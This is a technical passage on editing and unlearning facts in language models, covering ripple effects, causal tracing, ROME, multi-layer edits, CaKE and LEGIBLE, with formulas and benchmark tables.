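Writing out a consequence also turns a derived fact into a stored one. The model's base now includes who Alice's mother is as well as who her father is. If the developer later has to correct the father again, the stored fact about the mother will stay the same unless the system repeats the whole procedure. The base has changed from something like {p, if p then q} to {p, q, if p then q}, and each round of edits adds to the facts that the system must check in the next round.

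### Adjusting related facts together

Extra edits can also damage facts that should stay the same. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editing methods on GPT-J in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. On average, the model updated 63% of the related facts that should have changed and lost 65% of the nearby facts it should have kept.

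Their own method plans all the changes before it touches the weights. For each edit it collects the facts that should change and some that should not. Recall that an MLP block works roughly like a store of keys and values. For each fact i that should change, the method looks for a new value vᵢ that makes the model give the new answer oᵢ, and it chooses all the values at once by minimising

Σᵢ −log P(oᵢ | vᵢ) + α Σᵢ (1 + dᵢ) ‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σᵢ<ⱼ sᵢⱼ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

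The first term is small when the new answers are likely. In the second, Wkᵢ is the value that the current weights W return for the key kᵢ, so the term penalises large changes to that value. The penalty is heavier when dᵢ is high, meaning that the fact's key closely resembles the key of some fact to be kept. The third term keeps two values close together when their keys are close (a high sᵢⱼ), because one set of weights can't easily return very different values for nearly identical keys. The constants α and β set the balance between the terms.

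Before making the change, the method checks whether the planned values would really produce the new answers. It refuses the edit if the main fact fails this check or if more than one consequence does. It refused about 4% of requests in Llama 3 8B, where these were the results on RippleEdits:

| Measure | Best of nine other methods | Joint adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Edited fact recalled | 99.2% | 96.2% |
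| Logical consequences | 63.1% | 72.1% |
| Two-hop questions | 49.3% | 58.2% |
| Other relations of the same subject kept | 58.7% | 72.4% |
| Other objects of the same relation kept | 49.7% | 63.8% |

These figures count refused edits as requests, so the method did not raise its scores by leaving out hard cases. With the check switched off, the method still beat the others on every measure in the table except recall of the edited fact.

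Huang and colleagues gave all ten methods the same list of consequences to edit. Plain MEMIT then reached 58.3% on logical consequences, almost the same as with *ChainEdit*. The two experiments differ in other ways, but most of the progress on this measure since 2023 seems to come from having the list. Planning the changes jointly adds about 9 points and does more to protect the other facts. The best method still lost more than a quarter of the facts it should have kept.

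### Leaving the weights alone

A system can also keep the edits out of the weights. MeLLo, proposed by Zhong and colleagues, stores them as ordinary sentences. The model splits a question into steps. After it answers each step, the system looks up the most relevant edit, and the model corrects its answer if the two conflict. With one edited chain at a time, GPT-J answered 38.9% of the questions correctly, about as many as it had with written reasoning before any edits. With 3,000 edited chains stored, it answered 14.2% correctly, partly because the system has to find the right sentence each time.

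Likewise, Cohen and colleagues got their best results by just putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". GPT-3 averaged 78% to 90% this way.

MeLLo stores edits as a belief base, a list of sentences that anyone can read, and derives their consequences when asked a question. It doesn't save those consequences, so they can't become outdated. This takes more computation, since the model has to write out its steps every time.

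### Where should the list of consequences stop?

Most of an edit's infinitely many logical consequences are useless, but even the useful ones multiply quickly. If each changed fact implied five others, following the consequences for three steps would require 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 further edits. Dong and colleagues warn that the number of edits may grow exponentially as they add rules. Cohen and colleagues call the number of affected facts the severity of an edit. Giving Prince a brother would change few other facts, whereas moving Rome to France would change the country of the Colosseum, the language of the city and many others. Cohen and colleagues tested only facts within two hops of the edit.

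Improving coherence also stops being worth the effort at some point. Hase and colleagues note that people who see something puzzling think about it for a while and then get on with their lives, which is rational if they have other goals. They suggest comparing editing methods that use the same amount of compute, which no work they knew of had done.

A longer list also contains more wrong entries, and each one becomes a false fact in the model. When Huang and colleagues audited their lists, about one in ten had at least one wrong or conflicting entry among the facts they checked.

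The distinction between stored and derived facts suggests that a developer needs to write out only the consequences that the model gets wrong after the premise is edited, at the budget users will allow. This is a better stopping rule than a fixed number of hops. Anything already in D_c(B) for the edited base B can be left alone, even if it has many further consequences. The developer should edit the premise first, test the nearest consequences, and correct those that fail before testing more distant ones, because some of these will depend on the corrected facts.

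All the models edited in this research have 20 billion parameters or fewer. Newer and larger models combine facts much better, so they may need fewer extra edits. But they were also trained on more text, so they could have memorised more consequences.

### Removing a fact that can be derived

Sometimes a developer wants to remove a fact without replacing it, for example because it is private. This is called unlearning. In belief-change terms it is a contraction, so removing a derived fact means removing one of its premises. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of a model that "forgets" that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters.

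Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, made this precise. Let K be the facts in the model, R a set of rules, and Ω(K, R) everything that follows from K by those rules. Removing a set of facts U "deeply unlearns" a target fact k if

k ∉ Ω(K ∖ U, R)

so that the target no longer follows from what is left. Such a set is minimal if no smaller part of it would do. What remains of K after removing a minimal set is therefore one of the largest subsets that don't imply the target, which is how we contracted the belief bases in the Lyon example. The one difference is that the rules always stay.

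In their example, the fact to be removed is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model has also learned that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross. Removing only the first fact achieves little, since anyone can infer it from the other two. The inference isn't certain, because Wyatt could be Xavier's child from an earlier marriage, but even a likely inference can compromise privacy. The developer therefore has to remove one of the two premises too, and logic doesn't determine which.

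Wu and colleagues taught 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people to four models, the largest of which was Llama 3 8B. They used 48 rules to determine which facts could be derived from others. They then tried to remove 55 of the facts, one at a time, with four unlearning methods. Preventing a removed fact from being derived again could require removing more than ten others as well. For over half the facts in the dataset, they found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts to remove.

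They scored each attempt by recall, the share of the closest minimal set that the method removed, and by accuracy, the share of all other facts that the model kept. No method reached 0.8 on both. The closest result, in Llama 2 7B, was an accuracy of 0.77 at a recall of at least 0.8, meaning that deleting a single fact also removed nearly a quarter of the facts outside the minimal set. Even a recall of 0.8 falls short of the goal, because by their definitions, any recall below 1 means that some combination of retained facts still implies the target.

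*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes a method for choosing among the possible sets. It searches for routes by which a particular model could recover the target, including associations that no rule covers. It then picks the lowest-penalty set of facts that breaks every verified route, but any route the search misses stays open. The penalty plays the role of AGM's selection function.

When correcting a fact, the developer cares about D_c(B), what the model itself derives. Removing a fact is more demanding because the developer also has to worry about a person who asks the model for each premise and combines them on paper, even if the model can't combine them itself. That person can do much more reasoning than the model can in one forward pass, so the developer has to consider something much closer to Cn(B), everything that follows from the model's stored facts.

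### Withdrawing support in the prompt

Contraction is easier to study when the premises are in the prompt, where a researcher can withdraw one exactly. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* tested ten open-weight models this way. In the simplest task, a model had to choose the candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody had priority. The models first answered "B", the candidate with priority. The researchers then withdrew the statement about priority and asked again. The answer should have stayed the same in the half of cases where B also had the highest score, and changed in the other half.

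The other three tasks involved keeping track of a changing situation (bAbI) and logical inference (FOLIO and ProofWriter). These are average accuracies when the models answered without written reasoning:

| Task | Before the withdrawal | After it, if the answer should stay | After it, if the answer should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 100% | 46.7% | 93.1% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% |
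| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% |

The models dropped conclusions that had lost their support, but in three of the four tasks they dropped conclusions too readily. In the priority task, they kept the right answer only 46.7% of the time, although the scores that justified it were still in the prompt. Written reasoning raised this to 74.5%. Telling the models to review the remaining evidence added 8.6 points in the five models tested. Further training on the same task helped much more, but the improvement carried over only weakly to other tasks.

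This is the opposite of the usual error after a change to the weights, in which the model keeps old conclusions whose premises have changed. The difference could come from how the models interpret the request. Some of their written answers excluded candidate B altogether, as if the request had withdrawn B and not just its priority. A model that takes any correction as a sign that its answer was wrong would also do well when the answer should change and badly when it should stay. A test of editing therefore needs to include some consequences that should stay the same, or a model could score well by changing everything.

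### One edit and five consequences

Suppose the firm moves from Lyon to Milan, and the developer wants the model to answer five further questions correctly. She first makes the edit in a copy of the model and checks that it holds in several wordings. To apply the test of dependence, she makes other copies in which the firm moves to Madrid or Zurich and checks whether each answer changes to match the city. To apply the test of budget, she asks each question with and without written reasoning. The results here are invented, but research has found results of each kind.

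| Question about the firm | Result after the edit | Classification | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which country is it based in? | "France" in every copy | Stored separately | Edit to "Italy" |
| What is the capital of that country? | "Paris" at first, "Rome" once the country is "Italy" | Derived from the country | Leave |
| Who is the mayor of the city it is based in? | An unrelated name at once, the right mayor after written reasoning | Derived, but only at the larger budget | Leave, if users allow reasoning |
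| Which currency does that country use? | "The euro" for Milan, "the Swiss franc" for Zurich once the country is "Switzerland" | Derived, with the same answer as before | Leave, and check that it survives |
| Where does its chief executive live? | "Lyon" in every copy | Stored, and only made less likely by the move | Leave until there is evidence |

She ends up editing two facts, the city and the country. Editing everything on the list would have meant storing a capital and a mayor that the model can already derive, and guessing where the chief executive lives. If she had edited only the city, the model would have given the wrong country and capital.

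The order of the edits matters for the capital. After the first edit, the capital looks like another stale stored fact, and it proves to be derived only once its premise, the country, has changed. She needs the copy with Zurich to test whether the currency is derived. France and Italy both use the euro, so the answer for Milan would be the same whether the model derived it or had memorised it.

If the firm moves again, she will have to edit the country again too. If the firm instead asks her to remove its location from the model, then going by the same table, she will have to remove the country and the mayor as well as the city, since anyone who knows the mayor's name can look up the city. She will also have to consider the chief executive's home.

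Her plan assumes that an edit to the city takes effect everywhere the model uses it. If the edit changes only the direct answer, a derived consequence could stay the same and look stored. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) therefore tests edits to the first and second hop separately. Whether an edit works in both positions depends partly on which layers it changes.

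## Where in the network should an edit be written?

Suppose an edit changes the firm's home city from Lyon to Milan. A model needs this fact first when answering "Which country is the firm's home city in?" and second when answering "In which city is the chief executive's employer based?" Models usually look up the first fact of a chain in earlier layers than the second, so an edit that changes only some layers may work for one question and fail for the other. Developers of early editing methods looked for the place where a model stores a fact and edited there, without considering this difference when choosing layers.

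### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched for that place in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used a form of patching called causal tracing, which compares three runs of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save its hidden states.
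2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the model usually gets the city wrong.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one clean hidden state, at one token and one layer.

The effect of that state is the difference it makes to the right answer:

effect = P(Seattle, restored run) − P(Seattle, corrupted run)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 points on average. Putting back a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of them. At that token the MLP blocks had a much larger effect than attention, up to 6.6 points compared with 1.6.

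Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name. They also conjectured that any one of these layers could store any fact equally well.

### The rank-one update

To test this, they built the editing method ROME. It treats the second table of weights in one MLP block, W, as a key-value store with Wk ≈ v, where the key k is the whole pattern of activity inside the block. An edit that moves the firm to Milan takes three steps:

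1. Find the key k\*. The method runs the firm's name after 50 short random texts and averages the patterns at the last token of the name.
2. Find the value v\*. It searches for an output of the block that makes the model answer "Milan", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "The firm is a".
3. Change the weights so that the new key returns the new value.

The third step has an exact formula:

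Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here C describes how keys usually vary, estimated from Wikipedia text. The added term is a rank-one matrix, meaning a column of numbers times a row of numbers. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which equals v\*, so the block now returns the new value for the firm. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk. This change is small if k has little in common with k\* after C⁻¹ reduces the weight of whatever most keys share.

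The method worked well on direct questions. After edits that inserted false facts into GPT-J, the model rated the new answer more likely than the old one on 99.1% of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, it rated the true answer more likely 78.9% of the time, down from 83.0% before the edits. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer did about as well on paraphrases, but it reduced the figure for similar subjects to 10.3%.

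The formula also suggests that such an edit will fail unless the edited layer receives something close to k\*. Meng and colleagues note that an edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which needs a separate edit. An edit to a fact about the firm may also fail when a question refers to the firm only as the chief executive's employer, because the model has to identify the firm first and may do so only after the edited layer.

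### Tracing does not predict the best layer

ROME edits GPT-J at layer 6 by default, a choice based on tracing results averaged over many facts. For some facts, tracing points to layers well outside the early-to-middle range that ROME and MEMIT edit. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best at the layer where the trace for that fact is strongest.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They traced each fact, edited it at nine layers in turn, and measured how much each edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the maximum possible rise. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger traces (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and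 adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

For direct questions, the choice of layer may have mattered less than the first figure suggests. Edits averaged over 96% success at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from that layer.

Hase and colleagues got similar results with GPT-2 XL, with other editing methods, and when they tried to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what the other layers contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They did not find this explanation fully satisfying, because rearranging a transformer's layers usually breaks it, so it matters where information enters.

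The old fact may survive the edit. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (January 2026) reports that after ROME edits to GPT-J, the old answer was still among the ten most likely tokens in 46% of cases. In the terms of belief change, this looks more like expansion, which adds a belief without removing any, than revision, which also removes beliefs that conflict with the new one. The edited model gives the new answer because that answer's signal is stronger than the old one's.

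### One layer or several copies

Hase and colleagues tested the edited models only on single facts. The 2026 experiments on GPT-J used two-hop questions from *MQuAKE*, the benchmark of edited chains described earlier, and the model had to answer immediately. The edited fact was the first hop in 240 questions and the second in 359. The last column comes from a separate set of 100 edits and shows the share of prompts about similar subjects on which the model still preferred the true answer.

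| Layers edited | Right when the edited fact is the first hop | Right when it is the second hop | Average | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 16.1% | 76.3% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% | 14.6% | 69.3% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% | 11.6% | 65.6% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 6.7% | 65.6% |
| 5, 10 and 20 | 27.9% | 12.5% | 20.2% | 50.8% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 31.6% | 17.0% |

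No single layer was good for both hops. A single edit worked better in early layers for the first hop and in late layers for the second, as we would expect if the model looks up the two facts in order.

Late edits are also less reliable when a question is reworded, which partly hides this pattern. When asked directly for a second-hop fact in new wording, the model gave the new answer 80% of the time after an edit in layer 5, but only 28% after one in layer 20. Late edits probably fail more often because the key, the pattern used to identify the subject, changes more with wording in later layers. Keys for the same subject in two differently worded prompts had a similarity of about 0.80 at layer 5 and 0.50 at layer 25. As a rough correction, we can divide the two-hop accuracy by how often the model could state the edited fact. For second-hop edits, this gives 5% at layer 5 and 36% at layer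 20.

Writing the same fact into six layers raised the average to 31.6%, but all of the improvement was in the second hop. First-hop accuracy was lower than with layer 5 alone, partly because the edited model tends to give the new fact as its answer even when the question asks for something else. For example, after an edit that makes the Eiffel Tower the world's tallest building, the model may answer "Eiffel Tower", the bridge entity, when asked which country the tallest building is in. Among the questions the model would have got right if it could not answer with the bridge entity, the share it got wrong for this reason was 3% before any edit, 30% after an edit in layer 5 alone and 56% after the same edit in six layers.

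The damage to other facts rules this method out for most purposes. Specificity fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and the model's text became repetitive. The researchers computed each of the six edits separately on the original model and then applied them together. Each edit was strong enough to change the answer alone, so the six together are probably much stronger than necessary. A developer who wants to correct the fact again would also have to override six copies.

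### Editing early and late layers differently

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, tried to write a second copy of the edit in the form that a second hop needs. They first examined unedited GPT-J. At the last token of a two-hop question, the logit lens showed the bridge entity most strongly in layers 15 to 17 and the answer in layers 21 to 24. Weakening the bridge entity in the MLP outputs of layers 17 to 21 also made the answer less likely there. When the question named the bridge entity directly, they found no such peak at that token.

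They then edited layers 3 to 8 with PMET, a refinement of ROME. On two-hop questions, the edited model was right 64.3% of the time when the new fact was the first hop and 2.9% when it was the second. Before the edits, with the original facts, the figures were 50.6% and 41.7%.

The IFMET method makes each edit twice. To change the capital of Spain to Hartford, it first edits layers 3 to 8 with the prompt "The capital city of Spain is". It then edits layers 16 to 20 with a prompt that refers to Spain indirectly, "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". The first edit attaches the new value to the last token of "Spain", and the second attaches it to the last token of the whole prompt.

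This raised accuracy without written reasoning from 11.2% with PMET to 23.0% on 3,000 chains of two to four hops, and from 6.5% to 33.4% for edits at the end of a chain. A full edit took about twice as long. In a smaller test, the share of neighbouring facts that stayed the same fell from 78.6% to 69.9%, a much smaller loss than with six copies of a ROME edit.

Both the late layers and the two-hop prompt mattered in the second edit. In the smaller test, PMET alone got 15.9% of the multi-hop questions right, and IFMET got 28.4%. Editing the late layers with the ordinary one-hop prompt gave 17.7%, and editing the early layers with the two-hop prompt gave 15.1%. So the second edit has to be in the right layers and also match the hidden states that occur there when the model has derived "Spain" itself.

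However, the prompts for the second edit use the same relations as the test questions, which may explain some of the improvement. A prompt about Barcelona also trains the model to go from Barcelona to Hartford, which could create a shortcut. Testing chains with relations that the edit never used would show how much of the improvement depends on this overlap.

### Training the model to use the fact

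A developer can also leave the choice of layers to training. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) first looked at why models fail to combine facts they already store. When Llama 3 8B answered a two-hop question correctly, they detected the bridge entity at the last token in 68% of cases, first at layer 13 on average. When the second fact was one that the model never used successfully in any two-hop question, they detected the bridge entity in only 18% of cases, and not until layer 21.

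One argument against editing only one part of the network is that an edit in the early layers misses subjects that the model identifies later, and an edit in the late layers misses facts that the model has already used.

CaKE therefore fine-tunes all layers on text that requires the new fact. It uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. If the edit makes someone a citizen of Japan, the training text includes plain statements of this and two kinds of exercise:

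- Several people wear different colours, the person in question wears green, and the model has to name the country of citizenship of the person in green. The new fact is the last hop.
- A book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model has to give the page that mentions the person's country. The new fact comes first, and the model has to use the result.

The colours and page numbers are arbitrary, so the exercises don't reveal the answers to the test questions.

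On one version of *MQuAKE*, CaKE brought Llama 3 8B to 57.3%, compared with 27.6% for LoRA trained on plain statements, 23.2% for a reimplementation of IFMET and 17.6% for ROME. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. With Llama 3 70B, LoRA on plain statements already reached 53.2% and CaKE reached 65.4%, so a larger model seems to depend less on CaKE. These results suggest that the models lacked training in reasoning with the new fact.

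### An answer to say or an entity to read

Shi's *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (November 2026) disputes this explanation. It argues that the model can already reason with the new fact, but that fine-tuning writes the fact in the wrong form, as an answer to output rather than an entity the next hop can use. Balesni, Korbak and Evans had suspected something similar in the case of Russ and Hay.

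Only some of the questions in *MQuAKE* test this. If the edited fact is the last hop, the right answer is the word that fine-tuning taught the model to say. Models edited with plain fine-tuning answered 81% to 89% of these questions correctly. But each model had learned only the facts edited in one chain, so it could have repeated a new answer without taking either hop. If an unedited fact follows the edited one, the model has to use the new entity to get to the answer. On 213 questions of this kind, accuracy was about 30% with plain fine-tuning and no better with CaKE.

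One edit changed the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya's citizenship to Latvia. When asked for the official language of her country, the fine-tuned model answered "Latvia", the bridge entity. The model trained with CaKE answered "Russian", the language of her old country.

Fine-tuning helps most when the new fact is the last hop in a question. ROME and PMET show the opposite pattern. They attach the new fact to a named subject in early layers, which helps when the fact is the first hop but hardly at all when it is the second. An average over both kinds of question would hide this difference.

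### The patching evidence

Shi tested the explanation by patching hidden states in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B. Shi first saved the hidden state at an entity's name in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Japan". This state shows how the unedited model represents the entity.

Shi then put such states into two-hop questions, at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge. This raised the unedited models' accuracy from 0.03–0.06 to 0.20–0.26, on chains that Shi had not filtered for whether the model knew the second fact. Naming the entity in the question gave 0.22–0.34. The patch worked in early and middle layers but not in late ones. Qwen2.5, which has 28 layers, used the bridge phrase until about layer 24. When Shi blocked attention from later tokens to the phrase from that layer on, the model kept 99% of its right answers.

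Fine-tuning did not move the state at the bridge towards the new entity. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5, the median distance between the two (0 is a perfect match) was 0.70 before the edit, 0.79 after plain fine-tuning and 0.82 after CaKE.

The most direct test was to replace only that state in the fine-tuned models with the unedited model's representation of the new entity. In Qwen2.5, this raised accuracy on the 213 questions, written as sentences to complete, from 0.21–0.28 to about 0.55. The improvement was smaller in the other two models. Substituting the representation of the old entity or an unrelated one gave an accuracy of at most 0.20. So for many of these questions, the model could make the second step once it had the right input.

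### Matching the state that later layers use

Shi's method, called LEGIBLE, adds two terms to ordinary fine-tuning:

L = L_LM + w(L_read + L_keep)

L_LM is the usual training loss, which teaches the model to state the new fact. The second term deals with the bridge:

L_read = ‖h(d) − e‖² / ‖e‖²

For the firm, d would be a description such as "the firm's headquarters city", h(d) the hidden state at its last token, and e the unedited model's hidden state for "Milan" in "This is about Milan". Both states come from the layer where the second hop finishes using the bridge (layer 24 in Qwen2.5). The term is zero when the description and the name produce the same state.

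L_keep does the opposite for a few other firms. For each of them, with description d′, it penalises any move away from the state h₀(d′) that the unedited model had:

L_keep = average of ‖h(d′) − h₀(d′)‖² / ‖h₀(d′)‖²

The constant w sets the weight of the two new terms, and Shi used 3. The model being edited writes the descriptions itself, and the training text contains no two-hop questions. These are the results on the 213 questions, without written reasoning:

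| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts, before any edit | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| CaKE | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| LEGIBLE | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The models combined the new facts more often than they had combined their own. Shi found a similar advantage over fine-tuning on *RippleEdits* and on Balesni, Korbak and Evans's dataset of invented people whose favourite things are real. On that dataset, Llama 3 8B's score rose from 0.17 to 0.49, compared with 0.67 when the real entity was named directly.

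The result depended on the choice of target. Shi kept the layer, the weight and the descriptions the same and pulled the bridge towards other vectors. The vector that makes the model say the entity's name gave 0.22 to 0.23, the one that represents the name as an input word gave 0.25 to 0.27, and an unrelated entity gave 0.15 to 0.23. The models also seem unlikely to have just memorised the descriptions, because LEGIBLE did about as well on the three quarters of test questions that contained none of them word for word.

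LEGIBLE also improved Qwen2.5's use of facts it already knew. Shi rewrote these facts with LEGIBLE, adding no information, and asked two-hop questions whose second relation had not appeared in training. On questions where the model knew both single facts, accuracy rose from 0.75 to 0.89, while plain fine-tuning on the same text lowered it to 0.57. These scores are higher than those in the table partly because the prompts included examples of direct answers. D_c(B), what the model can reach from its stored facts in one forward pass, had grown, even though the belief base B, the stored facts themselves, had gained no proposition.

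### Does the model still need practice?

Shi concludes that a lack of reasoning was not the problem. The evidence for this is good when the second fact is an old one. Some of CaKE's exercises require the model to take the new country and find a page number, which should help, but the exercises made no clear difference on the 213 questions. Another method, which trains a model on multi-hop questions that the model writes, scored only 0.34 to 0.38.

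But the models in these tests had already practiced combining facts. They knew 86% to 91% of the second facts and could combine the facts in about half of the original chains. The small transformers described earlier failed for a different reason, because their training had never used certain facts as a second hop. Shi's method also needs a familiar entity to copy, and the model has no established representation of an invented bridge such as Hay. Shi's explanation could be right for new facts that lead to familiar entities, and lack of practice could explain failures where the second fact is itself new.

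The tests covered two-hop questions about entities, in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, plain fine-tuning reached 0.38 and LEGIBLE 0.78, so the problem remained at that size. Nobody has shown that it exists in the largest models. In most tests, each edit had its own added weights, so edits could not interfere with each other.

LEGIBLE also changes facts it should leave alone. After its edits, the models kept 46% to 66% of their correct answers about other subjects of the same relation. Plain fine-tuning kept only 26% to 42%, but AlphaEdit, a more recent relative of ROME, kept 93% to 99%. AlphaEdit also did surprisingly well on the 213 questions, scoring 0.46 to 0.53, but it got at most 12% right when only the second hop was edited. A developer who cares most about protecting other facts, and expects users to name the edited subject, might reasonably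 prefer AlphaEdit.

### Checking the edit before blaming the consequence

A derived consequence can look stored if an edit changes only the direct answer, and Shi's measurements suggest that fine-tuning often does this. After plain fine-tuning of Qwen2.5, the bridge at layer 24 was closer to the old entity than to the new one in 62% of the questions.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes the model to place the firm in Milan, but it still answers "France" when asked for the firm's country. She can patch the model's representation of "Milan" into the bridge and see whether the answer changes. If it changes to "Italy", the model can derive the country from the city, so she should write the city again in a form the second hop can use, without adding "Italy" as a separate edit. If it stays "France", that is evidence that the model stores the country separately, though the patch may have missed the layers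 that matter.

She also has to test more than one form of question. Models can store a fact separately for different tasks, and Elhelo and colleagues warn that an edit aimed at one format may leave the old fact intact in others. Even small changes of format matter. After PMET edits to the first hop, GPT-J was right 64.3% of the time when Zhang and colleagues asked a question and 43.4% when they gave it a sentence to complete. Shi's main scores count an answer as right if the model succeeds in either form. Qwen2.5 with LEGIBLE had a combined score of 0.71, but scored 0.63 on sentences to complete and 0.48 on questions.
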